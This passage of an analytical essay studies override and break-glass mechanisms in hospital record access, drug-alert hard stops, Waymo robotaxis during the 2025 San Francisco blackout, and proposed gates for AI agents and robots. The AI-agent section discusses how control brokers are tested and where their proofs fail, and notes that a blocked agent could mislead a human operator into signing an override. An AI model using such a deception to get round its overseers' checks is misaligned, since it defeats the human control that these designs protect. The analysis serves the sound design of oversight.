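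The chief engineer's signature met a requirement like the one in paragraph (y), that a senior person approve beforehand, but it was little use without a rule about what counted as a good enough reason. Even a perfect rule on bypasses would not have been enough, because no device blocked the most dangerous step. The operators had brought the reactor to a state in which the standard safe action was dangerous. An override skips the gatekeeper's check for a safe way back, so whoever approves one needs to know whether the stop button will still be safe to press afterwards.

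## Hospitals: emergency access to records and drug alerts that cannot be dismissed

The NRC expected nuclear operators to depart from their licences rarely. Hospital staff override the rules on access to patient records far more often, with more than 54,000 overrides in one month at eight Norwegian hospitals. Hospitals have also made certain drug orders very hard to push through, so researchers have been able to count what people do when an override is easy and when it is hard.

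### Breaking the glass

Hospital software usually uses each person's job and ward to decide who may open a patient's record. This can fail when an unconscious patient arrives and the doctor on duty has no recorded connection with them. Many systems therefore offer break-glass access, named after the fire alarm behind a pane of glass. The doctor gives a reason and gets access immediately, the software records it, and somebody should review it afterwards. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* (2026), a design for a card that patients would carry, includes a "Break Glass" button that works this way. Developers are building similar mechanisms for AI agents.

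American law requires a route of this kind. Under eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, part of the federal rules on health data, organisations that hold electronic patient records must have a procedure for obtaining necessary information in an emergency and a means to "record and examine activity" in their systems. The section doesn't define an emergency, name anyone who may declare one, or set the share of accesses that organisations must examine. The emergency procedure is mandatory, but an organisation may replace encryption with another measure if it documents why encryption would be unreasonable.

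Lillian Røstad, a Norwegian computer scientist, argued in *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) that clinicians must be able to bypass access control because care is unpredictable, and in a crisis information matters more than privacy. Most safety-critical systems fail closed, meaning they refuse access when in doubt, but hospitals allow it. This makes sense for records because missing an allergy can kill a patient, which an unnecessary look at a file usually can't. It would be a poor default for the AI at the dam, where allowing an action by mistake could drown people.

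### How the exception became routine

Norwegian hospitals have two ways around the access rules. Emergency access, which one widely used system calls "blue light", is for real emergencies, and under the national code on security, hospitals are to follow up every use as a deviation. A more general exception, "green light" in the same system, covers legitimate work that the rule-makers did not foresee, such as giving an opinion on a patient in another ward or taking a call from a patient's family.

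Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital system that relied heavily on exceptions to its access rules. They concluded that staff used these exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The log was also useless for catching misuse, because it was huge and most of the recorded reasons were picked from a standard list or uninformative.

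*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a master's thesis on access to Norwegian patient records, reports figures from Røstad's later research for one month at eight hospitals. Staff used the general exception 54,096 times, which was 17% of all the times they opened a record, and emergency access 67 times. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff authorised themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records.

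So almost none of these overrides had to do with emergencies. They happened because access rules were built around wards and job titles, while patients moved between wards as their diagnoses changed. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, a third of the heaviest users of the override didn't deliberately choose the reason they gave. When researchers interviewed 17 frequent users, about half called the procedure irritating and the others said you get used to it.

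The 67 emergency uses are more encouraging. With a separate route for everyday gaps in the rules, emergency use stayed rare enough for somebody to check every case by hand. An AI gatekeeper that often fails to find proofs for safe actions could use the same arrangement. If operators had only one override for both slow proofs and floods, the flood entries in the log would be hard to find among thousands of entries for slow proofs.

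The Hospital Italiano in Buenos Aires asked users for reasons on a much larger scale. Alassia, Benítez and colleagues (2015), in *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, analysed a year of accesses there, 20.5 million in all. The hospital's rules covered 85% of them. For the rest, about three million, a pop-up window required the user to pick a reason or write one.

Users wrote their own reason about a million times, and 52% of what they wrote was nonsense or acronyms that the researchers couldn't interpret. Written reasons became much less common in the second half of the year. The researchers suspected that people had learned to choose "patient under my care" instead, because it took only two clicks. Nobody checked whether the patient really was under their care. (Part of the drop may have another cause, since new residents start in June and July and probably wrote more reasons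 at first.)

The other written reasons were more useful. Nutrition staff, referrals and billing accounted for 43% of the total, all ordinary hospital work that the rules had left out. The hospital added new rules to cover the cases it found. Røstad and Edsberg also thought the informative reasons in their log could show how to meet people's needs without resorting to exceptions. An override log seems better used to find faults in the gate than to find culprits, at least while most overrides are innocent.

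But a hospital can also reduce overrides by giving staff too much access. Hystad describes a hospital group in southern Norway that gave staff wider access than it had originally wanted, partly because staff found the exceptions cumbersome. Its log would then show fewer exceptions even though patients had less privacy. The same could happen if an AI's operators complained about blocks and somebody loosened the specification in response, so we can't treat a falling override rate as good news without checking what changed.

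### Who reviews the log

Emergency access to My Health Record, Australia's national system, is rare enough that somebody can ask about each use. Patients can lock their record with a code, but the emergency function overrides it and gives full access, according to the *My Health Record Emergency Access Summary Assessment Report* by OAIC, the country's privacy regulator. Each use automatically notifies the Australian Digital Health Agency, which runs the system, according to *Are you using the My Health Record ‘break glass’ function appropriately?*, Avant's guide for doctors.

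*Implementation of the My Health Record System* (2019), by the national auditor (ANAO), reports that emergency uses rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019. The agency asked the provider to explain each use. Some providers never answered, so the agency couldn't tell whether those uses had breached anyone's privacy. Some of the answers it did receive suggested that the provider had broken the law. *Third party minimum cyber compliance for My Health Record skipped* (2019) reports that neither the agency nor the providers had told the regulator about any of these cases.

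Asking about every use therefore did not establish what share was improper. PortSwigger's *Audit finds centralized database puts patient privacy at risk* reported widespread misuse because only 8.2% of uses were as intended. That figure is the share of uses on records that had an access control to override. In the other 91.8%, the clinician used emergency access on a record that the patient had never restricted. Some of those clinicians may have been snooping, but many probably pressed the wrong button or did it out of habit.

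The review failed at its last step because providers faced no penalty for not responding, and the suspicious cases stayed with the agency that ran the system. Australia did have a complete record and a reviewer who asked questions, both of which the chemical plant at Illiopolis lacked. The NRC's one-hour reporting rule seems much better, though the NRC also has so few departures that following up is much easier.

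Large hospitals can't question everyone. Staff at Rikshospitalet opened records more than a million times in October 2010 alone. Hystad describes a trial of pattern-recognition software at Oslo University Hospital, which scored about 7.3 million look-ups by how far they departed from normal use. Only 150 got an especially high score, and department heads pursued 29 of them. That is a manageable number, but unusual behaviour isn't always improper, and improper behaviour may look normal, as when a nurse reads a neighbour's file on her own ward. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* also warns that an inaccurate training baseline makes detection worse. If staff open half of all records through an exception, software trained on their habits may treat exceptions as normal.

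In one of the Norwegian surveys Hystad collected, 17.6% of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers admitted to having read a record at least once without a good professional reason. But 5.1% had also avoided reading something they should have read, because the log would show it. In a later survey of 264 staff in Oslo, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the log had deterred them in this way. Reviewers of an AI gatekeeper's overrides should likewise expect some operators to let a wrong block stand, because nobody gets into trouble for obeying the gatekeeper. The NRC's promise to punish only unreasonable departures is meant to prevent this.

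Designers are also trying to limit how much each override reveals. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes that emergency access should open only the parts of a record that the emergency calls for. The system would authorise a request using the requester's verified identity, the patient's claimed identity, and an "inferred emergency state". Narrowing access is a good idea, as it is for a railway override that leaves the most important locks in place. Inferring the emergency is riskier, because if the software fails to recognise an unusual one, it will refuse the doctor's override through the same sort of mistake that made her need it.

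### Alerts that doctors click past

Hospital software also checks electronic drug orders against the patient's other drugs, test results and conditions, and warns the doctor of dangerous combinations or doses. The doctor can dismiss a "soft stop" warning and continue with the order, but a "hard stop" blocks the order.

Doctors dismiss most soft stops. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a systematic review, cites an older range of 49% to 96% for the share of drug safety alerts that are overridden. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people see so many unimportant warnings that they stop reading them.

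Doctors may be right to override most alerts, so a high override rate doesn't show that they are reckless. Suppose doctors override 90 out of 100 alerts and two thirds of those overrides are right. Then 60 of the alerts were false alarms, and 30 were warnings the doctors should have heeded. The false alarms are a fault in the software, but they also help cause the 30 mistakes, because doctors who see many false alarms learn to distrust the warnings.

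### A nearly hard stop in Philadelphia

The best evidence on hard overrides comes from a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, reported in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar, Aberra and colleagues, 2010). The trial tested an alert against prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom, who led the trial, called this one of the "very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", so the alert was about as well founded as such alerts get.

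The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, to two groups. In the intervention group, anyone who ordered one drug for a patient on the other, or both together, saw a message that the system could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could get past it by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems, or could bypass the software by phoning the pharmacist. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls this a "nearly hard stop" because the way around it was deliberately inconvenient. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the combination, as was already the hospitals' practice.

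The desired response was that the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes:

| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Drug reordered within ten minutes | 83 | 128 |

The odds of reordering were therefore 83 to 111 with the stop and 128 to 20 without it, an odds ratio of about 0.12. The researchers' adjusted ratio was also 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33). This is a very large effect, although the ten-minute limit may have exaggerated it, because a pharmacist's phone call could easily come later than that.

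Even so, clinicians reordered the drug after 83 (43%) of the nearly hard stops, and in 78 of those cases the drug was warfarin. A gate that takes some effort to override will not stop people who are sure they need to override it, and many of these clinicians may have been right.

The trial began in August 2006, and the researchers planned to run it for seven months. The university's ethics board ended it after six because two patients in the intervention group had waited too long for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The board had originally objected to the trial because it thought the alert would so obviously help that withholding it from the control group might be unethical. It had also asked for monitoring in case somebody got hurt.

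Accounts differ on whether the delays harmed patients. Penn Medicine reported that no patient was harmed, but in Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?*, Strom said the alert "actually hurt people". The published paper calls the delays clinically important. The disagreement may be over whether a dangerous delay counts as harm if the patient recovers, much as the verdict on the spillway depended on what "harmed" meant.

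The trial can't show whether the hard stop did more harm than good, because it measured prescribing and not how many serious bleeds the stop avoided. If the intervention group had behaved like the control group, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders instead of 111. The stop therefore prevented about 85 quick reorders, or roughly 21 for each of the four patients whose treatment it delayed. The hospitals could identify those four patients, but not any patients the stop had saved from bleeding. Ending the trial was still understandable, since the board had a duty to the four and the hospitals could go back to relying on pharmacists. But people who review an AI gatekeeper will likewise see its mistakes and not the harm it prevents, so they may loosen a gate that is saving lives.

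### How hard should an override be?

Easy overrides work well when the rule is often wrong, because clinicians know facts about the patient that the software lacks. But people then get used to overriding. A doctor who types nonsense into the box for override reasons a dozen times a day will probably do the same when a warning matters.

A hard stop gets people's attention, but it makes every gap in the rule more dangerous. The Philadelphia researchers had foreseen one good reason for combining the drugs and let prescribers bypass the alert quickly in that case. Patients with other good reasons had to wait for someone to make a phone call. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year at its hospitals receive both drugs, sometimes with good reason, so these were not freak cases.

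Later reviews are more favourable to alerts than the trial might suggest. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing. Most of those that looked at patients' health also found a benefit. In one exception, wound infections rose after the introduction of an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic courses after heart surgery. Powers and colleagues systematically reviewed hard stops and concluded that they have an important role but need careful testing with the people who will use them. TechTarget reports that clinicians in one of the reviewed studies accepted the hard stops well, probably because they rarely saw one.

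The case for hard stops therefore depends heavily on how rare wrong blocks are. If a stop is nearly always right, it can be difficult to override, because few people will suffer from the difficulty and the rest will take the stop seriously. If it is often wrong, making it harder to override just shifts harm from the people the rule protects to people whose situations its writers didn't foresee. Where a mistaken override would not be catastrophic, an AI gatekeeper could start with easier overrides for rules that produce many wrong blocks, then make overriding harder as the rules improve.

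The time an override takes matters as well as the thought it demands. The Philadelphia stop made clinicians find a pharmacist, which takes time whether or not the pharmacist knows something they don't. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes a system at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan that asked for a password instead, which is quicker but provides no second opinion. In an emergency it may be better to let the action through and have the pharmacist call straight afterwards, while there is still time to reverse it. This works for a daily pill but not for opening a spillway, because the released water can't be recovered.

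Software can also be designed to persuade doctors with better information. In a set of American trials called INSPIRE, the ordering system estimated each patient's risk of having bacteria resistant to standard antibiotics and showed it to doctors choosing a drug. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* (Gohil, Septimus, Kleinman and colleagues, 2024) tested this for urinary infections, and Gohil and others (2025) extended it to skin infections. In the pneumonia trial, a package built around these prompts cut the use of broad-spectrum antibiotics by 28.4%, measured in days of treatment, according to APhA's *Electronic prompts could improve antibiotic selection for pneumonia*. Patients did not stay in hospital longer, and the time before any transfer to intensive care did not change. A risk estimate for a particular patient is much harder to dismiss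 than a general warning about a drug, and it gives a doctor who disagrees something specific to check.

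## Robotaxis waiting for human confirmation: San Francisco, December 2025

A doctor who hit the hard stop in Philadelphia could phone a pharmacist, which works as long as one is free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left hundreds of driverless cars facing dark traffic lights, and many needed a person's approval at about the same time. Staff fell behind on the requests, and some cars stood in the road until someone answered.

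The cars belonged to Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in the city. A substation fire had cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the power company's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, explains that the software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes also sends remote staff a request to confirm that the car should go. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the requests spiked and a backlog formed.

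Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, that a car that has sent a request waits until someone deals with it. The check therefore fails closed. It is not a formally verified gatekeeper, because nobody had to prove that a crossing was safe and the software asked for help only when it was unsure. Staff approval was also a routine part of the service, whereas an override is an exception. The cars are still a useful precedent, because hundreds of them held back an action for the same reason until a person approved it.

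### The evening of 20 December

Waymo's account can be checked against SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency filed on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments as well. Together with Mission Local (2025), which reported Waymo's public announcement, they give this sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
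| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark. Waymo reports no notable trouble at them for several hours. |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it. |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power. City dispatchers begin calling its hotline. |
| About 5:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down. |
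| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car. It arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:43 | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a fire crew's route. Ten minutes later one of them is still on hold. |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service. |
| 6:00–8:00 | Reports of stuck cars to the city reach their peak. |
| Soon after 7:00 | Waymo announces the suspension. |

Judging by the reports, the worst two hours came after Waymo had suspended the service. The cars were still on the streets after their rides were cancelled, and many probably had to cross more intersections with dead traffic lights to return to their depots. Anyone planning an emergency shutdown of a fleet of AI systems should check whether the shutdown needs approvals from the same overloaded staff.

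### What the numbers count

At a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo declined to give the number of stoppages, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. Three weeks later it disclosed that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the regulator defines as stops of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car resuming driving on its own.

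KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gave the number of stoppages as the number of cars, reporting more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA, the county transport authority, made the same mistake. There were only 829 cars, so some of them must have stopped more than once. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) correctly described nearly 1,600 stoppages.

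Dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate, because some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo has not published the number of confirmation requests, and at a city hearing in March 2026 it declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, so the best evidence on duration comes from the people stuck behind them. The city identified 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked public transport, and one vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

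The city thinks its figures are far too low, because staff busy with the emergency had little time to write things down. Its records show that first responders moved at least four cars, while Waymo knew of two. Reviewers of AI gatekeeper overrides could face the same problem if the company and the people on the spot keep separate logs, and both logs are most likely to have gaps during a crisis.

### How a queue forms

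Suppose, with invented numbers, that remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute and that 60 arrive on a normal day. Nobody waits long. Then a blackout raises the number to 150. The backlog now grows by 50 a minute, so after 20 minutes there are 1,000 unanswered requests, and a new one has to wait 10 minutes. If *a* requests arrive each minute and staff can answer *c*, where *a* is larger than *c*, the wait after *t* minutes is:

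wait = *t* × (*a* − *c*) / *c*

Each minute of the surge adds half a minute to the wait. If requests then return to 60 a minute, staff need another 25 minutes to clear the backlog.

Hiring 20% more staff would cut the wait after 20 minutes from ten minutes to five, but the queue would still be growing. Cutting requests by a third would prevent the queue altogether. When requests are near the staff's capacity, a fairly small increase can turn prompt answers into gridlock, which may be why the same checks had worked in smaller outages.

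A real queue of cars differs a little from the calculated one. A car that is already waiting presumably doesn't send a second request about the same junction, so the queue can't grow much beyond the size of the fleet. But the order in which staff answer requests matters more than it does in the calculation. A commentary by Stanford CIS pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. Answering requests in order of arrival could also leave an ambulance waiting while staff dealt with cars on empty streets. Waymo has since told the city that it created a triage system.

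In March 2026 Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED. That can be plenty on a normal day, because cars run into difficulty at different times. Suppose each of 3,000 cars independently has a 1% chance of needing help in any given minute. About 30 will need it, and the number will very rarely exceed 50. A blackout removes that independence, just as flying through one cloud did for the A321's three sensors. If all 829 cars in the affected area had sent a request at once, each of the 70 operators would have had about 12 to answer, even with no requests from other cities.

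An AI gatekeeper's operators would be exposed to the same surge in requests if many controllers shared a world model. A flood or a grid failure could invalidate one assumption behind thousands of proofs, and every gate would refuse within minutes. The number of people needed for overrides would then depend on the largest common failure rather than the average number of refusals. A queue of 1,000 would also give operators a strong incentive to approve requests without looking, like the hospital staff who typed nonsense when asked for a reason, though nothing suggests that Waymo's staff did this.

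### Safe for one car

Waymo's caution was reasonable for each individual car, because a stationary car is less likely to kill someone than one that wrongly enters a dark junction. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* likewise requires a car to be able to reach a complete controlled stop after a dangerous failure. The car should move a safe distance from the travel lanes "to the extent practicable".

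But hundreds of cars can each stop safely and together block the routes that ambulances need. This is also likely to happen when those routes matter most, since San Francisco's fire department had 801 calls in the 24 hours from that Saturday morning, 58% above its average. Every one of those stops would satisfy a specification that covers one car at a time. To prevent the blockage, the specification would have to cover the rest of the fleet and the city's emergency routes, for example by limiting how many cars may wait on the same street. Similarly, backup controllers may be safe individually but harmful when they all take over at once.

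### Who may move a stopped car

San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct a robotaxi with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone, and a remote worker tries to reposition it. If that doesn't work either, the company may release control so that a firefighter can move the car.

This procedure depends on reaching the company. Between about 3 and 8 p.m. on the day of the blackout, dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, mostly on hold, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The emergency route therefore failed for the same reason as the ordinary one, which is a serious flaw in any override. Operators of an AI gatekeeper should have emergency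 staff who never handle routine approvals.

Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo himself. He had also had to text the company on 8 June 2025, after dispatchers made five calls about cars in areas they had asked it to avoid. It helped that he could reach the company, but relying on the mayor to do so is a poor emergency procedure.

California passed a law in 2024 to deal with some of this, and its requirements applied from July 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the current section of the Vehicle Code, which requires a human operator to answer the hotline within 30 seconds and to be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. If the car has an override that works from inside, the company must give police and firefighters access to it in an emergency and train them to use it. Police and firefighters may then immobilise the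 car completely or move it as needed.

The law defines an emergency as a sudden event that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. This is broader than the nuclear operator's right to break the licence, which doesn't extend to saving property. The difference seems right, because a firefighter who moves a car can see the street and usually can't do much damage. Moving the car also bypasses the AI altogether, as opening a spillway by hand does, so nobody has to trust the AI's next proposal.

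Firefighters can't drive a car that has no steering wheel or pedals, though. For commercial cars of this kind, a new law, SB 1246, will require the company's remote staff to be able to put the car into neutral so that an official can move it, or to move it as the official directs. So removing the steering wheel gives remote staff back a power that firefighters would otherwise have had on the spot. Even where first responders can move the cars themselves, doing so takes them away from other work. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, complained that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance".

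### What changed in 2026

Waymo built an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. Marking regions is probably the most useful change, because one decision about the shared cause replaces hundreds about individual cars. But if someone marks the wrong region, many cars may act on the mistake, so this ability needs controls like those for correcting a railway interlocking's record of the track.

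At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives apologised and said they had improved staffing for large incidents, but couldn't say how many people they had added. The fire and emergency departments wanted their "avoid the area" messages to go straight into Waymo's software, but the company would not commit to that.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) settled part of the argument in April with new rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that local emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and that a company must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes. Such an order does little good if a car is waiting for permission to cross a junction. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size or the weather in which it operates. The rules partly implement the 2024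 law, so the blackout wasn't the only reason for them. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

While considering a request from Waymo, CPUC staff asked the company for more information, and in May it supplied procedures for keeping riders safe during disruptions (CPUC, 2026). Waymo's cars contributed to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations, and ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Lurie asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies.

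SB 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September, deals with the queue. From July 2028, companies must have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions and enough staff to respond immediately to every request. They must also send local technicians when an emergency official asks, and tell the city at once where their cars are if a fleetwide failure may obstruct traffic. Cities will be able to seek penalties of up to $10,000 when a car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

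Planning for the maximum is right, but the law bases that maximum on the company's own hazard analysis and capacity planning. A company that doesn't consider a citywide blackout will underestimate the maximum. Regulators could do better by choosing the scenario themselves, or by adopting San Francisco's proposal that companies test their emergency plans in exercises with the city.

In November 2026 Waymo avoided the problem by withdrawing its cars. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported on the 18th that the company had suspended service after several cars caused jams on flooded streets. On the 23rd it paused all service in the city before the next storms arrived, according to Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*. Withdrawing the cars is sensible when there is a forecast, but an earthquake would come without one. It might also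 take down the mobile network, in which case SB 1246 excuses the company from responding immediately.

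## Gates for AI agents and the European right to override

Waymo's cars sent requests for people to confirm individual crossings, and during the blackout there weren't enough people to answer. AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software or machines. Engineers who build gates for these agents want automatic checks to handle ordinary actions and people to handle only the exceptions. Several designs published in 2026 describe how those exceptions would work. From December 2027, European law will also require that people can override the output of certain high-risk AI systems, which may include some gatekeepers.

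### A broker that holds the keys

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a gate for agents that manage cloud computing, where one bad command can delete a database or open a private network to the internet. Companies usually control access to such systems by giving each person or program an account with certain permissions. This works poorly for an agent because anyone who tricks it can use all its permissions. In He and Yu's design, the agent holds no credentials that could change anything. It can only propose an action to an admission service, which assesses the proposal and signs a certificate if it approves. The agent then takes the certificate to a broker, which alone can make the change.

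This certificate is weaker than the one in ARIA's design. It shows that the admission service approved the action but doesn't prove that the action is safe. If the service approves something harmful, the broker will carry it out, as He and Yu acknowledge.

Before acting, the broker checks that:

1. the admission service's signature is genuine;
2. the request matches the approved action, including its target and details;
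3. the certificate has not expired;
4. the policy behind the approval is still the current one;
5. nobody has revoked the certificate, which staff can do for all certificates at once by advancing a global counter;
6. the live system has not changed too much since the approval;
7. nobody has used the certificate before;
8. the cloud platform, or a proxy under the broker's control, can hold the action to its approved limits.

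Suppose an agent gets approval to open a firewall port for a new service, and somebody shuts down that part of the network before the agent uses its certificate. The sixth check fails and the port stays closed. If all eight checks pass, the broker obtains a temporary credential for that one change, makes the change and signs a record of the result.

The broker also signs a record of each refusal, with the failed check and a reason. This is an improvement over the situation at Bad Aibling, where the signaller had to work out the reason from lamps on a panel.

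At its stricter assurance levels, the broker fails closed. It treats every certificate as revoked if it can't reach the service that keeps the revocation counter, and it also refuses if it can't read the state of the live system. Otherwise an attacker could cut the broker off from the network and then use old certificates. The drawback is that a network fault may block the agent that was about to repair it.

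### What the prototype's tests measured

He and Yu built a prototype of about 4,200 lines of code and ran it on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. In 5,000 trials of each configuration, the broker added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to a Kubernetes change and 136.9 milliseconds to an AWS firewall change. (The paper's conclusion gives 195 milliseconds for AWS, which doesn't match its measurements.) Checking the live system accounted for 62% of the AWS delay, which is too short for someone changing a firewall to notice.

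They also injected 1,000 cases each of nine kinds of attack or fault, including requests without a certificate, reused certificates, outdated policies and a lost connection to the revocation service. The broker rejected all 9,000, although it relied on its last known revocation count for up to five seconds after losing the connection. When staff revoked certificates, the broker took 2.6 seconds on average to start refusing them, and 5.2 seconds at most. In 50 simulated crashes, it never made a change twice or lost track of whether a change had happened.

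These results are good evidence that the code does what its designers intended, but weaker evidence that nobody could bypass the broker in some other way, because the researchers chose faults that it was built to catch.

In one test with a simulated workload, the broker refused 4.2% of requests when the tolerance for changes in the live system was set to zero. Many of these refusals were probably unnecessary, because the simulated changes included edits to a firewall's description or tags, which seldom make an action dangerous. On an ordinary day, unnecessary refusals do little harm because the agent can go back to the admission service for a new certificate. But in an emergency the live system is likely to change much faster, and an agent could keep returning with certificates that are already out of date.

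None of the reported tests covers the emergency override.

### An override outside the theorem

He and Yu included an override because production systems sometimes fail in unexpected ways. A human operator signs an emergency request with a key that no agent holds. The broker verifies the signature and makes the change only if a separate emergency policy permits it. Each override raises an alert and leaves a permanent, high-priority entry in the log.

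They also sketch a proof that, under their assumptions, the broker prevents an untrusted agent from causing a change to the live system unless the change matches a certificate that passes the checks. They place the override outside this theorem and argue that it doesn't weaken the result, because agents have no access to the emergency keys.

The argument is valid, but only because the theorem is limited to the agent's own path. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents make 100,000 certified changes in a month and operators push through another 50 by override, five of them by mistake. The theorem holds for that month, and it would still hold if operators had pushed through 50,000 changes or if every override had done serious harm. Someone who hears that the system has a security proof could easily assume that the proof covers the overrides too.

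The theorem is also true only if "cause" means making the request oneself. Suppose a blocked agent sends an operator a misleading report, and the operator believes it and signs an override. In the ordinary sense of "cause", the agent has caused a change without a certificate, which the theorem rules out. The proof covers agents that go straight to the cloud platform or bring the broker a bad request, but not agents that work through a person.

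Elsewhere in the paper, He and Yu trust people less. Their threat model does not assume that local operators and administrators are honest or competent, because they "could attempt malicious emergency overrides". Yet administrators' keys authorise an override. The remaining protections are the emergency policy, the alert and the log, and He and Yu don't specify who writes the policy, who receives the alert or whether an override needs a second signature. If the same administrators control the policy, the alert and the log, little would prevent one of them from making a malicious override.

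Nobody can prove that an operator will judge well, so it is reasonable to leave human judgement out of a theorem. But much of the override path is software, and designers could prove, for example, that no override takes effect before its log entry exists, that each override expires, and that certain prohibitions stay in force regardless of who signs. Dutch railways apply the last principle by letting a train pass a red signal only if the interlocking has locked the route.

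The override also depends on the broker, which has to verify the signature and make the change. The override can help when the revocation service is unreachable, but not when the broker is down. Waymo's emergency hotline had a similar weakness during the blackout.

He and Yu's design handles the period after an override, which no earlier approval covers, better than ARIA's does. Its check for changes should catch older certificates that relied on whatever the override altered, so agents would have to seek approval again under the new conditions before continuing. This doesn't guarantee a safe return to normal operation.

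### Five modes of authority over a robot

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate for robots that offers five modes of human authority. For example, a deployment can require approval for work near people but not for work in a simulator.

| Mode | What the person can do | Can it let a held action through? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval required | Confirm an action before it starts | Yes |
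| Approval on escalation | Decide only the high-risk cases | Yes |
| Interrupt | Pause or stop the robot at any time | No |
| Takeover | Control the robot directly | The person can perform it instead |
| Review only | Inspect what happened afterwards | No |

An organisation could adopt the interrupt mode and truthfully advertise human control, although nobody could get a blocked action through.

The gate can also modify an action instead of refusing it. If a robot proposes picking up an object near a person, the gate may allow it with less force and at lower speed. This seems a good way to reduce the need for overrides, and it resembles the railway rule that the first train past a failed signal must run on sight. It won't always work. For example, a spillway that opens halfway may flood both the house and the town.

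Qin and colleagues prove that no request reaches the robot without passing the gate's checks. Requests that the gate denies or escalates go to a human override interface or a rejection log, and the proof does not cover what happens to them after that. But if a person approves an escalated request, the robot must carry out an action that did not pass. The paper describes human decisions as feeding into the gate's final outcome, so perhaps the approval counts as a pass. In that case the proof covers overrides only by relabelling them as passes, and it does not show that they are safe.

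The gate can also approve unauthorised requests. In 1,000 randomised simulation trials, it intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. It detected 61.3% of the violations that arose while the robot was already moving. A person who relies on the gate to escalate problems won't hear about the ones it misses.

### Asking people less often

Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, tries to prevent the overload that Waymo's staff experienced. If operators must approve every irreversible action, busy ones will start approving everything without reading it. Metere's gate therefore requires their approval less often once somebody has verified the "skill" the agent is using, a package of instructions and scripts for a type of task.

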